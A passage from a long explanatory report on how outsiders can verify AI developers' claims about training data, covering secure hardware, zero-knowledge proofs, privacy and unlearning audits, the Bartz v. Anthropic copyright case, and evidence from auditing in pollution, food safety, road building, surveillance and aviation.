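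Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% of the running time for common operations, though two of their results were slightly higher. They compared against the same work in a confidential virtual machine, so these figures exclude the overhead of the virtual machine itself. With the data on disk, training a 124-million-parameter model took 425 minutes instead of 401. The overhead for fine-tuning models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters was about 2% or less.

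Checks on the dataset itself slowed down much more. Collecting statistics on 74 million records took 577 minutes instead of 332, because fingerprinting a record took about as long as examining it. The delay would still be manageable for the example developer, since eight processor cores, each taking 2.5 milliseconds per document, could fingerprint a billion documents in less than four days.

Scale is the bigger problem. The largest model Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch had 124 million parameters, and training it used a single H100. Leading developers spread a training run over thousands of chips, and the team leaves proofs of distributed training to future work.

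### What secure hardware takes on trust

A verifier who accepts the signed record has to assume that:

- Intel and Nvidia designed and built the chips correctly and protected the signing keys.
- Nobody has extracted secrets through side channels, such as small differences in timing or power use.
- Nobody has physically tampered with the machine, for example by attaching a device to the memory or swapping the graphics chip.
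- Somebody competent has reviewed the software, because a fingerprint identifies a program without showing what it does.

The assumption about physical tampering is harder to justify if the developer owns the data centre, because the developer then has both the opportunity and a motive to tamper. Renting the machines from a cloud company would help if the verifier trusted that company. The unannounced inspections in Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level would also make tampering riskier.

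Zero-knowledge proofs avoid these assumptions about hardware because their security rests on mathematics. They also don't depend on a particular chip. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a paper on proofs of a model's outputs, points out that hardware attestation ties the verifier to specific confidential-computing chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A developer that trains on those would need a different system.

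### Proving a share without showing the data

To verify that at most 1% of the documents are machine-generated, the verifier needs only one number, the machine-generated share. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of verifying such a share, using much simpler data such as census records.

The first is to infer the share of women in the training records from the finished model. The verifier trains 1,000 small models on her own data, with different known shares of women, and then trains a classifier to recognise the share from a model's first layer of weights. This worked perfectly when the records contained only women or no women, but badly in the middle of the range. In a test where about half the records had to be women's, a classifier set to accept 5% of the models that failed this requirement accepted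 only 13% of the models that met it. A dishonest developer could also fool the classifier by slightly altering the first layer. Training the classifier on altered models reduced this problem but didn't always solve it.

The second way uses secret sharing. The developer splits every value in its data into two random-looking numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of two independent servers. Together the servers can calculate the share and train the model without either seeing the data. This gives the right answer as long as the servers follow the rules and don't collude. Calculating the share took few resources, but training even these small networks took 18 to 35 minutes, and the servers had to exchange 229 to 1,438 gigabytes.

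Duddu and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. The verifier starts with the classifier, and developers rejected at this stage can appeal and be checked with the more resource-intensive method. Alternatively, the verifier can use that method to randomly check developers that the classifier accepted.

Neither way suits the example developer. The census tests varied the share in steps of ten percentage points, which is far too coarse for a limit of 1%, and no verifier could afford to train 1,000 large language models for comparison. Secure hardware is more promising, because a program inside the virtual machine could go through all the documents and produce a signed count. But unlike a person's sex in census records, machine authorship is rarely stated on web pages, so the program would need a detector, and the signed count would include the detector's mistakes.

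### Checking for banned sources

Suppose a verifier has a list of 5,000 pirate sites and asks whether any of the billion training documents came from one of them. The developer is willing to answer but won't reveal the documents or their sources.

| Step | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the data | The developer commits to each document together with its web address | A program takes a fingerprint of each document and its web address as it reads them |
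| Agree on the question | The verifier sends the list, and both sides define a match | The same, and the verifier reviews the matching program |
| Answer | The developer proves that it compared every address with the list and found no match | The hardware signs the answer with the fingerprints of the program, the list and the data |
| Connect the data to the model | The developer proves every training step | The hardware signs a record of each stage of text preparation and training |
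| Main obstacle | The cost of proving the training | Trust in the hardware, and training across many machines |

In both cases, the verifier would learn only that there was no match. If there was a match, the developer would have to admit it or refuse to answer, and a refusal at this stage would look suspicious.

Comparing web addresses takes far less computation than comparing photographs, so answering the question is easier than proving that the answer describes the data used to train the model. Without that proof, the developer could answer truthfully about a clean dataset and train the model on a different one.

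Secure hardware needs an unbroken chain of signed records to connect the original data to the trained model. Before training, software converts the text into numbers and may drop the web addresses, so the dataset used in training has a different fingerprint from the one the verifier asked about. A signed record of the conversion can link the two. If the developer started from an existing model instead of random weights, the verifier needs the same evidence about that model's training data, because it could have included a pirated book.

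Until full proofs of training become practical, a developer could prove its answer about the committed data and let an auditor repeat parts of the training on a trusted cluster, as in proof-of-training-data. This could easily miss a few books that were used in training but left out of the committed data.

### Correct answers about the wrong thing

Even if the developer proves that no address matched the list, the novelist's book could still be in the data. Someone may have copied it from a pirate site into a collection on Hugging Face, so the recorded address is Hugging Face's. The pirate site may be missing from the verifier's list, or the developer may have changed the address before committing to it. The proof would be valid in each case because it covers only the addresses the developer supplied and the list the verifier chose.

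Secure hardware has the same weakness. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish between running a program correctly and giving it correct data. In their example, a system that fetches a weather report can guarantee that the report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues likewise say that a complete audit needs separate evidence that the input data is valid and that the developer prepared it properly.

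Better records at the time of collection would solve part of the problem. A crawler running in secure hardware could sign the address of each site as it fetched a page, and the developer couldn't change the address afterwards without invalidating the signature. This would help with new pages but not with archives others had already collected, and it wouldn't show whether the site had any right to publish the book.

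The hazardous-biology filter raises a similar problem. With either method, the developer could prove that a particular version of the filter examined all one billion documents and passed every one. That would be much stronger evidence than a log, but it wouldn't show what the filter missed. Because the proof would establish exactly which version the developer used, an auditor could look for misses by running a seeded test on that version.

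## Which properties can only be verified in the procedure?

So far, examining a developer's procedures has been a substitute for examining its items. An auditor tests a filter with planted documents because nobody can reliably judge a billion documents, and the test would be unnecessary if someone could. But some claims cannot be verified from the items alone, even by someone who judges every item correctly.

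Some claims could be true of one developer and false of another even if their training data and weights were identical. A verifier can't check such a claim by examining the data or the weights, and has to find out what each developer did. The lists of numbers that pass on a fondness for cats come close to this case, because they look harmless unless the inspector knows which model wrote them. Promises about privacy, deletion, lawful acquisition and equal treatment are also claims of this kind, though some fit better than others.

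### Differential privacy

Suppose the example developer fine-tunes its model on letters from a hospital and promises each patient that her letter will make almost no difference to the result. Differential privacy states this promise mathematically. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for privacy audits, gives the usual definition. A training algorithm *M* that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of possible results,

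Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72. If training without the patient's letter has a 1% chance of producing a model that links her name to her diagnosis, including the letter can raise that chance to at most 2.72%, plus δ. If δ is negligible, someone who was 50% sure that her letter was in the data could become at most 73% sure by studying the model. When ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee is weak.

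The definition compares probabilities, but a finished model is only one result. Suppose the hospital reports that 37 of its patients have a rare disease. It may have published the exact count or added a random number to hide whether any particular patient was included. Only the second procedure protects the patients, but either can produce 37. The definition also covers every pair of datasets, including ones the hospital never held, so it can't be a property of the letters themselves.

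To check a claim that ε is 1, the verifier must therefore start with the algorithm. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew et al., 2026) describes the standard one. At each step, it limits how far any single example can move the weights, then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The verifier can calculate ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps and how often each record comes up. Developers can train at least small language models this way. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy from the start.

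The verifier also needs evidence that the developer ran this algorithm. A zero-knowledge proof of training could supply it if such proofs took less computation. Evidence of one faithful run may not be enough, because a developer that trained 20 models and kept the one that remembered the letters best would break the promise even if every run followed the algorithm.

### What a privacy test can refute

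An auditor can still test a privacy claim from the outside. The usual method is to plant canaries, which are made-up records, in the training data. The auditor puts some canaries in, leaves similar ones out, and then tries to tell from the finished model which were in. If δ is small, the results give a lower limit on ε, as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) explains:

ε ≥ ln((hit rate − δ) / false-alarm rate)

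The hit rate is the share of planted canaries that the auditor identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unplanted canaries that she wrongly thinks were planted. If her hit rate is 40% and her false-alarm rate is 5%, ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. To allow for chance, she should use a cautious estimate of each rate. If those estimates are 36% and 7%, the lower bound on ε falls to about 1.6, which would still refute a claim that ε is 1.

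Suppose instead that she identifies 10% of the planted canaries with the same 5% false alarm rate. The formula then gives a lower limit of 0.7 for ε. The true value could be 1 or 8, because a cleverer auditor might have done better, so failing to find a leak doesn't set an upper limit on ε.

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) illustrates how much an audit's result depends on the auditor's skill. The researchers tuned the canaries to be easy to detect, and in some comparisons their lower limits were several times higher than in earlier work. They also audited image classifiers trained with ε set to 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1. At ε = 1, the tuned canaries no longer had a consistent advantage, probably because the added noise hid most of what the models had memorised.

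Many modern audits plant hundreds or thousands of canaries in a single training run, so testing one model can be enough to refute a privacy claim. An audit cannot confirm the claim, however many models it tests.

### Deleting a record from a trained model

A patient might later withdraw her consent and ask the developer to remove her letter. Deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The developer can retrain the model from the beginning without the letter, which is expensive, or try to adjust the existing weights until they resemble those of a retrained model. Researchers call both methods machine unlearning.

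Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove from a model's weights that a developer has removed a record. At each training step, the algorithm calculates how each example in a small batch would change the weights and applies the average change. If two examples would move a weight by 2 and 6, the average is 4. Two other examples that would move it by 3 and 5 also give 4, so the new weight doesn't reveal which pair the developer used.

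A dishonest developer could exploit this without retraining anything:

1. It finds every step in its training transcript that used the patient's letter.
2. For each of these steps, it searches for a batch without the letter that would have changed the weights in almost the same way.
3. It replaces the original batches in the transcript with these substitutes.

The weights don't change, but the transcript now describes a model that was never trained on the letter. A verifier who repeats the steps and allows for small rounding differences would accept the transcript.

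Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches of 1,000 images that excluded the image to be forgotten and kept the batch whose update came closest to the original step. The distance between the resulting weights and the real ones was about one millionth.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the same weights can count as both having and not having learned from a record, so a definition of unlearning has to refer to the algorithm. They compare this with differential privacy, which also describes an algorithm and not its output. The developer would have to use a method known to remove a record's influence and supply evidence that it had used that method.

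Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that producing almost the same training step is very different from producing the same one. They found conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same step, and a verifier can check these conditions quickly. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably. In the announcement of a talk on the work, Baluta suggests that courts could use such a test in disputes between artists and AI companies over what a model was trained on.

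Later work supports the reply. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025) found that existing attacks don't reproduce the original training steps closely enough to escape detection. In theory, infinitely many substitute batches may reproduce them exactly, but most would consist of impossible data, such as images with pixel values outside the permitted range.

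How much this reply helps depends on the verifier's equipment. If her chips round differently from the developer's, she has to tolerate small differences, and a good forgery might pass. If she can replay each step bit for bit, as with OPEN-1B, an error of one millionth would expose the forgery. That weakens the claim of Thudi and colleagues that a training transcript can't settle the matter. But the verifier still needs the transcript, which records the procedure, because the final weights alone wouldn't be enough.

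Another response is for the developer to make a promise about the model's outputs instead. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes judging unlearning by a statistical test of those outputs, because auditors generally can't check the usual comparison with a retrained model. A patient may care more about what the model reveals than about how its weights arose. But a model could pass the test while her letter still influences its weights, so the developer should state whether it is promising to remove that influence or only to pass the test.

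### Testing whether deletion worked

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests several ways of adjusting the weights. It defines successful unlearning using ε, the parameter used in differential privacy, which here limits how easily anyone could distinguish the adjusted model from one trained without the deleted data.

In each trial, they trained a model on about half of a set of candidate batches and then ran the unlearning method to remove those batches. The auditor examined the resulting model and guessed which batches it had been trained on. If the unlearning worked, the guesses should be little better than chance. They ran many such trials, using CIFAR-100 (a standard collection of small images) and text by Shakespeare.

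The lower limits on ε were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, so the audit gave no reason to doubt the guarantee. The limits often exceeded 50 or 60 for methods without one, such as training further on the remaining data. At an ε of 50, a deleted batch could make some results more than 10²¹ times as likely, which is no protection. Limits can be this high because the auditor guesses many batches at once and would be extremely unlikely to get nearly all of them right by luck.

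The audit is good evidence against the methods that failed. For the others, assurance comes from the mathematical proof, and a developer's customers would still have to check that the developer used the method. Sarmasarkar and colleagues could run training and unlearning as often as they liked, but an outsider with a single finished model couldn't repeat their test.

### The same novel, bought and pirated

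Whether a developer obtained a book lawfully is a fact about the book's history. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered a company that had obtained the same books in two ways.

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate libraries. It later hired a former Google executive to find another source, and spent many millions of dollars on printed books. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic had five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* and at least one that it had bought and scanned.

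Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025, before any trial. He treated Anthropic's copying as several separate uses:

- Using the books to train language models was fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without permission.
- Scanning the books it had bought was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a printed one and stayed inside the company.
- Downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, and buying a copy later would not cancel the company's liability.

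A reader of *The Herd* couldn't tell from the story which copy was lawful. A scan and an e-book might differ in their page headers, but Anthropic removed headers, footers and page numbers before training. It could also delete duplicates, so there might be no sign in the remaining copy that another had existed. The infringement lay in downloading and keeping the pirated books, some of which Anthropic never used for training, so the training set was the wrong place to look for it.

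The evidence came from file names, library catalogues and what employees wrote and said, including that the company would keep the books "forever". Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet of what went into its training mixes, then took it back. Alsup held such gaps in the record against the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do much the same when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

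If the example developer claimed to have obtained all its documents lawfully, a verifier would need similar evidence: receipts, licences, crawl logs and download records. The evidence has to identify individual documents, because a general policy of buying books wouldn't show where a particular novel came from.

The parties settled before the trial over the pirated library. AP (2026) reported that a judge approved the $1.5 billion agreement on 20 July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were due in the week of 23 November.

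The website also has a searchable list of the works, so a novelist can look up her own book, which the EU's training summaries don't let her do. A match means that the settlement covers the book, but it doesn't show that Claude learned from it. The list has far fewer entries than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded, so a missing title doesn't prove that the company never had the book.

### The same rule for everyone

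Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, wrote about computers that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a visa. They call one of the things people can reasonably demand procedural regularity. Its main requirements are:

- The decision-maker applies the same rule to everyone.
- It fixes the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs for a case could reproduce the decision.
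- If the rule involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result controls the random numbers.

The result of a visa lottery isn't enough to verify that the draw was fair. An applicant who loses can't tell whether her number wasn't drawn or an official removed her name. She couldn't tell from a full list of winners either, because a fair draw could have produced the same list.

The idea also applies to filtering training data. Suppose two newspapers publish similar articles, and the developer's quality filter keeps one newspaper's articles and discards the other's. An inspector with access to every document and decision might notice the inconsistency, so inspecting items can sometimes reveal unequal treatment.

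But a developer that wants to exclude one newspaper could look for a feature the paper happens to have, such as an unusually high share of opinion articles, and write a rule against it. It could then apply the rule to every site. All the decisions would be consistent, so the inspector would find nothing wrong. To detect this, she would have to know that the developer wrote the rule after looking at the newspaper.

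Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptographic commitments to prevent this. The developer would publish a fingerprint of its filtering rule before collecting the data, and later prove that it had applied that rule to each site. It could keep the rule secret. However, if the developer already knew which newspapers it was likely to collect, it could have written an unfair rule before publishing the fingerprint, so a verifier would still have to examine the rule and ask why the developer chose it.

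### When a sound procedure gives a bad result

A developer can satisfy any of these definitions and still harm someone. For example, an algorithm that publishes each record in full with a probability of one in 100,000, and otherwise ignores the data, is differentially private with an ε of 0 and a δ of 0.00001. Given a billion records, it would publish about 10,000 of them. A developer with that much data therefore needs a far smaller δ, and a verifier who checks only ε would miss the problem.

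The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If the developer cuts its text into windows of 4,097 tokens and treats each window as a record, a 100,000-word novel fills about 33 of them. An ε of 1 for each window then becomes an ε of 33 for the whole book, which means that including the book could change the probability of a training result by a factor of more than 100 trillion. A limit that loose gives the novelist no useful protection. *Canaries in the Bank* audits a stronger guarantee, which treats everything from one user as a single record.

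Deletion can also fail to protect someone when the developer does it properly. *Forget Unlearning* points out that people may ask for deletion because of what a published model has revealed, which makes the records in the database depend on one another. The remaining records can then reveal something about a deleted one, even if the developer retrains the model from scratch.

Records showing that a developer acquired its books lawfully don't show whether its model reproduces them. A developer could buy every book it uses, and its model might still print whole chapters for anyone who asked. The plaintiffs in the Anthropic case didn't allege that Claude had done this, and Alsup noted that they would have had a different case if it had. Checking for this requires someone to examine what the model writes.

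## Does auditing procedures improve results in other fields?

For decades, governments have overseen factories, food companies and public works by checking their procedures. Researchers can often measure the results by counting illnesses, sampling wastewater or digging up roads. Some of these schemes clearly worked, while others created paperwork but little improvement.

### Firms that write their own rules

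Management-based regulation requires each firm to study its own production, work out where the risks are, decide how to control them, and document this work so that an inspector can check it. It differs from regulation that tells a factory which equipment to install or limits its chimney emissions.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in 2003. They recommended the approach mainly where the two usual ones, requiring a particular technology and setting limits on harm, fail because firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and the regulator can't easily measure the harm. It makes sense to leave the decisions to the firm there, because it knows most about its own risks. AI training seems to fit these conditions, since developers build their pipelines differently and nobody can reliably count the hazardous documents among a billion.

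Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, quote a warning from the same 2003 article that the conditions that stop a government from setting a technical standard may also stop it from recognising good management. A regulator that can't write a standard for biology filters may struggle to tell a good filtering plan from a bad one.

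### What planning achieved

In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturers to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants under these laws with plants in other states, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by 30% more than the others, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller), the final report on the grant that funded this research.

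That is a large effect for laws that set no limit on releases. One explanation is that some changes both reduce pollution and save money, but managers don't look for them because searching takes time. A firm that has to search anyway will usually adopt what it finds. An AI developer might likewise discover that removing duplicates from its training data saves computing and makes the model less likely to reproduce someone's book. A hazardous-biology filter saves the developer nothing, so a duty to plan would probably achieve less there.

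The 30% figure is based on releases that plants reported themselves, and a plant had to report a chemical only if it used more than a threshold amount. Stavins and Miller found that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts releases may have come from plants that dropped below this threshold and stopped reporting, though they may still have been releasing the chemical. If the planning laws gave plants an extra reason to drop below the threshold, Bennear's estimate is too high. The EU's training summary has a similar weakness, because a developer could avoid naming a public dataset by splitting it into pieces that each fall under the 3% threshold.

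Food safety rules can be judged by illness data that companies don't report themselves. Since the early 2000s, US juice makers have had to identify the points where dangerous microbes could enter or survive, set controls there, and keep records. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used national outbreak data from 1998 to 2008 to estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar group that the rule didn't cover.

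The juice rule also requires treatment that cuts levels of the most resistant dangerous microbe by a factor of 100,000, so it isn't a pure test of planning. An equivalent rule for AI would require the developer to have a filter that meets a minimum catch rate.

OHSAS 18001, an older workplace safety standard, is a closer parallel to the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI management. It too requires certain processes but no particular result. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched certified US workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared their injury records over time. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. Workplaces that sought certification also had fewer injuries to begin with, so a customer who just compared certified and uncertified firms would overestimate the effect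 of certification.

Voluntary schemes have a weaker record overall. Coglianese and Nash describe a US programme for metal finishers that about 300 firms joined. The firms became cleaner, but they had made many of their improvements before the programme began. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those that adopted an environmental management system because a customer demanded it reported fewer spills and better energy use, but no significant difference in air and water emissions. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management Based Regulation* (2009) cites a finding that mandatory schemes have the clearest effects, but notes that there is little evidence.

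### Paying pollution auditors to be accurate

None of this explains how to make an audit truthful. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat does, in unusual detail.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors typically charged about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

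The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real work.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the audited plants' readings and took the same measurements, typically ten days later.
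- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, false passes were 80% less common. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

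A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants' average pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual spread between readings. The dirtiest plants improved most, presumably because the regulator punished them most severely and would now learn how much they polluted.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee does little if the plant can still bribe the auditor, and re-checks do little if plants can keep choosing lenient auditors. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

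The re-checks suggest that random samples would be a good way to check whether an auditor of AI training data told the truth. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 of the example developer's documents and reports that 0.8% are machine-generated. A second auditor could re-read a random 2,000 of them in about 105 hours. If the first auditor had knowingly passed 100 machine-generated documents as human, the second would probably find about 20 of them. This check takes far less work than looking for a rare document among a billion.

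The second reading also has to measure the same thing as the first. In Gujarat, the engineers used standard instruments at the same outlets. Honest reviewers often disagree about whether a document is machine-generated, so if their pay depended on accuracy, they could lose money through bad luck unless the pay scheme allowed for such disagreement.

### Auditing every road

An auditor can also re-check other people's work directly, rather than re-check another auditor. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, it raised the rate to 100% and told the officials in advance.

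To measure theft, independent engineers dug into the finished roads to see how much sand and rock they contained, estimated what each road should have cost, and compared this with what the village said it had spent. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share of spending by eight percentage points. A good deal of money still went missing, since an audit doesn't always uncover theft or lead to punishment. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have moved to areas the auditors didn't check.

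According to J-PAL's *Controlling Corruption*, a briefing from an MIT research centre, each audit cost $500 and improved the road by $1,165 on average. After all costs and transfers, the villages were $245 better off per audit.

Olken also tried encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of spending. Olken suggests that a free-rider problem explains the difference. An underpaid worker has good reason to complain, but no single villager gains much by proving that the road is short of gravel.

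The same difference probably applies to complaints about training data. A novelist has a personal reason to find out whether a developer used her book, so a complaint tool may work for copyright. Nobody has a similar personal reason to look for hazardous biology instructions, so an overseer should expect few useful complaints about them.

The Indonesian result supports random checks of individual items, but auditors there visited every project, so it doesn't show how much a 20% chance of an audit would have achieved. The Gujarat experiment suggests that 20% can be enough when auditors expect to be checked repeatedly. If an auditor files ten false readings and each has a 20% chance of being re-checked, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be.

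### A court that approves the rules

US surveillance law is one example of oversight that begins with rules instead of cases. In 2008, Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let the government collect messages from US companies without a warrant for each person, if the people targeted were foreigners abroad. Each year, a special court reviewed the agencies' procedures for choosing targets, for handling the messages they collected and, from 2018, for searching them. The court didn't approve individual targets, who numbered about 292,000 in 2024, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

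When Americans write to a target, their messages can end up in the database. FBI staff could search it for an American's name if they had reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

The official compliance figures looked excellent for years. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported an incident rate well below 1%. That rate was the number of reported incidents divided by the number of phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers under surveillance. An American worried about FBI searches would instead want to know the share of searches that broke the rules.

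Justice Department lawyers found serious problems when they reviewed individual searches. A court opinion from April 2022, which the government released a year later, describes a search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The lawyers concluded that only eight of the search terms were tied closely enough to foreign influence to meet the standard. Judges had approved the search rules, but they couldn't have found this search by reading those rules.

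The most effective remedy may nevertheless have been changing the procedure. Until 2021, the FBI's software included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out. The FBI then required users to opt in and tightened its approval rules. Official statistics show that the number of search terms about Americans fell from almost three million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year. The FBI's internal auditors found that the share of compliant searches rose from 82% to 96%. If 4% of the 119,000 search terms were still used improperly, that would be nearly 4,800 improper uses.

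In 2024, Congress required the Justice Department to review every FBI search for an American within 180 days. The FBI counted only about 5,500 such search terms that year, so reviewing them all had become realistic. This history supports Evelyn Douek's argument for fixing systems instead of single decisions, but reviewing individual searches showed what needed fixing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let employees of aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying new planes on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

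The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the regulator knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the regulator. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of employees with this authority reported undue pressure.

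Boeing and the regulator maintained the plane had complied with the certification rules. The committee took two fatal crashes of a compliant plane as evidence that the rules and the system for applying them were inadequate.

The disaster shows how delegation can go wrong when the people who judge a product depend on its maker for their careers. A single case doesn't show that delegation usually fails, and flying became much safer over the decades in which regulators delegated some of this work. An AI company's internal auditors would face the same career pressure. Reporting to the board, as Gomez and colleagues propose, would help only if the board wanted to hear bad news before a launch.

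Even when a harm is visible and measurable, oversight doesn't help much if the overseer is slow to act. The regulator also had a chance to correct the mistake after the first crash. It estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed about three months later.

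### Can an audit become a ritual?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often reassure outsiders without informing them. Auditors can't examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its internal controls, and the organisation then builds controls that are easy to audit. A clean report may reveal little about the work itself. Because nobody can say how much assurance an audit provides, people tend to respond to a scandal by asking for more audits.

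Power describes two ways auditing procedures can go wrong. The audit can become detached from the real work, for example if a developer kept perfect filter logs that its engineers ignored. Or the work can change to suit the audit, for example if engineers tuned a filter to catch the kind of document that auditors usually plant.

Gujarat's old system fits the first description almost perfectly. Everyone involved knew the reports were unreliable, the regulator hardly read them, and auditors sold them for less than the measurements would have cost. The early compliance rate for Section 702 was also more reassuring than informative. The 737 MAX fits less well, because Boeing employees had important information and didn't pass it on. A more thorough audit might have found it.

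Other findings count against a strong version of Power's thesis. Gujarat's auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed, even though they filled in the same forms. The juice rule and the workplace standard seem to have prevented illnesses and injuries. The risk of an audit becoming a ritual therefore depends on the audit's design, and independent measurements of the result seem to be one of the better protections. These measurements aren't always necessary, since the pollution-planning laws seem to have had some effect without them.

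### What carries over to AI training

The Gujarat reforms would be fairly easy to copy in principle. A regulator or industry fund could assign and pay the auditors, and a second team could recheck a random sample of their work. Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

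Random assignment requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they were measuring familiar pollutants. Far fewer organisations could competently audit the training of a leading AI model, and a developer might reasonably object to some of them because they also work for its competitors. Pooling specialists from several organisations would help, but would make the developer's secrets harder to protect.

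Bennear also had tens of thousands of plants to compare, so the peculiarities of any one hardly mattered. But only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and they change their methods every few months. Even if a new audit rule worked well, researchers might not be able to separate its effect from the effects of other changes.

The biggest difference between these fields and AI training is whether anyone can measure the harm later. A polluting factory keeps polluting, so an engineer who returns ten days later can usually tell whether the auditor lied. Contaminated juice makes people ill within days, and health agencies count outbreaks. Hazardous biology instructions or poisoned documents in a model's training data may have no visible effect for years.

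Other industries with rare disasters also have this problem. Safety+Health's *Clarity of design can boost effectiveness of safety regs in high-hazard industries* reports that a committee of experts, convened at the request of the US pipeline regulator, found the effect of safety rules hard to gauge because the events they aim to prevent are rare. A year without a pipeline explosion or an AI-assisted biological attack is therefore only weak evidence that the rules meant to prevent it work.

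An overseer of AI training therefore needs to create results that it can measure sooner. Planting hazardous documents to test the filter produces results within days, much as the return visits did in Gujarat. Testing the finished model on biology questions takes longer. Neither test measures the harm itself, so a developer could do well on both and still cause it. The overseer has no such early measure for an undeclared library of books, because it can't plant test documents in a dataset it doesn't know exists.

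## When must an overseer go back to individual items?

An overseer that chooses not to read a developer's documents still needs to make lying about them too risky to be worthwhile. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to check and the other decides whether to break the rules.

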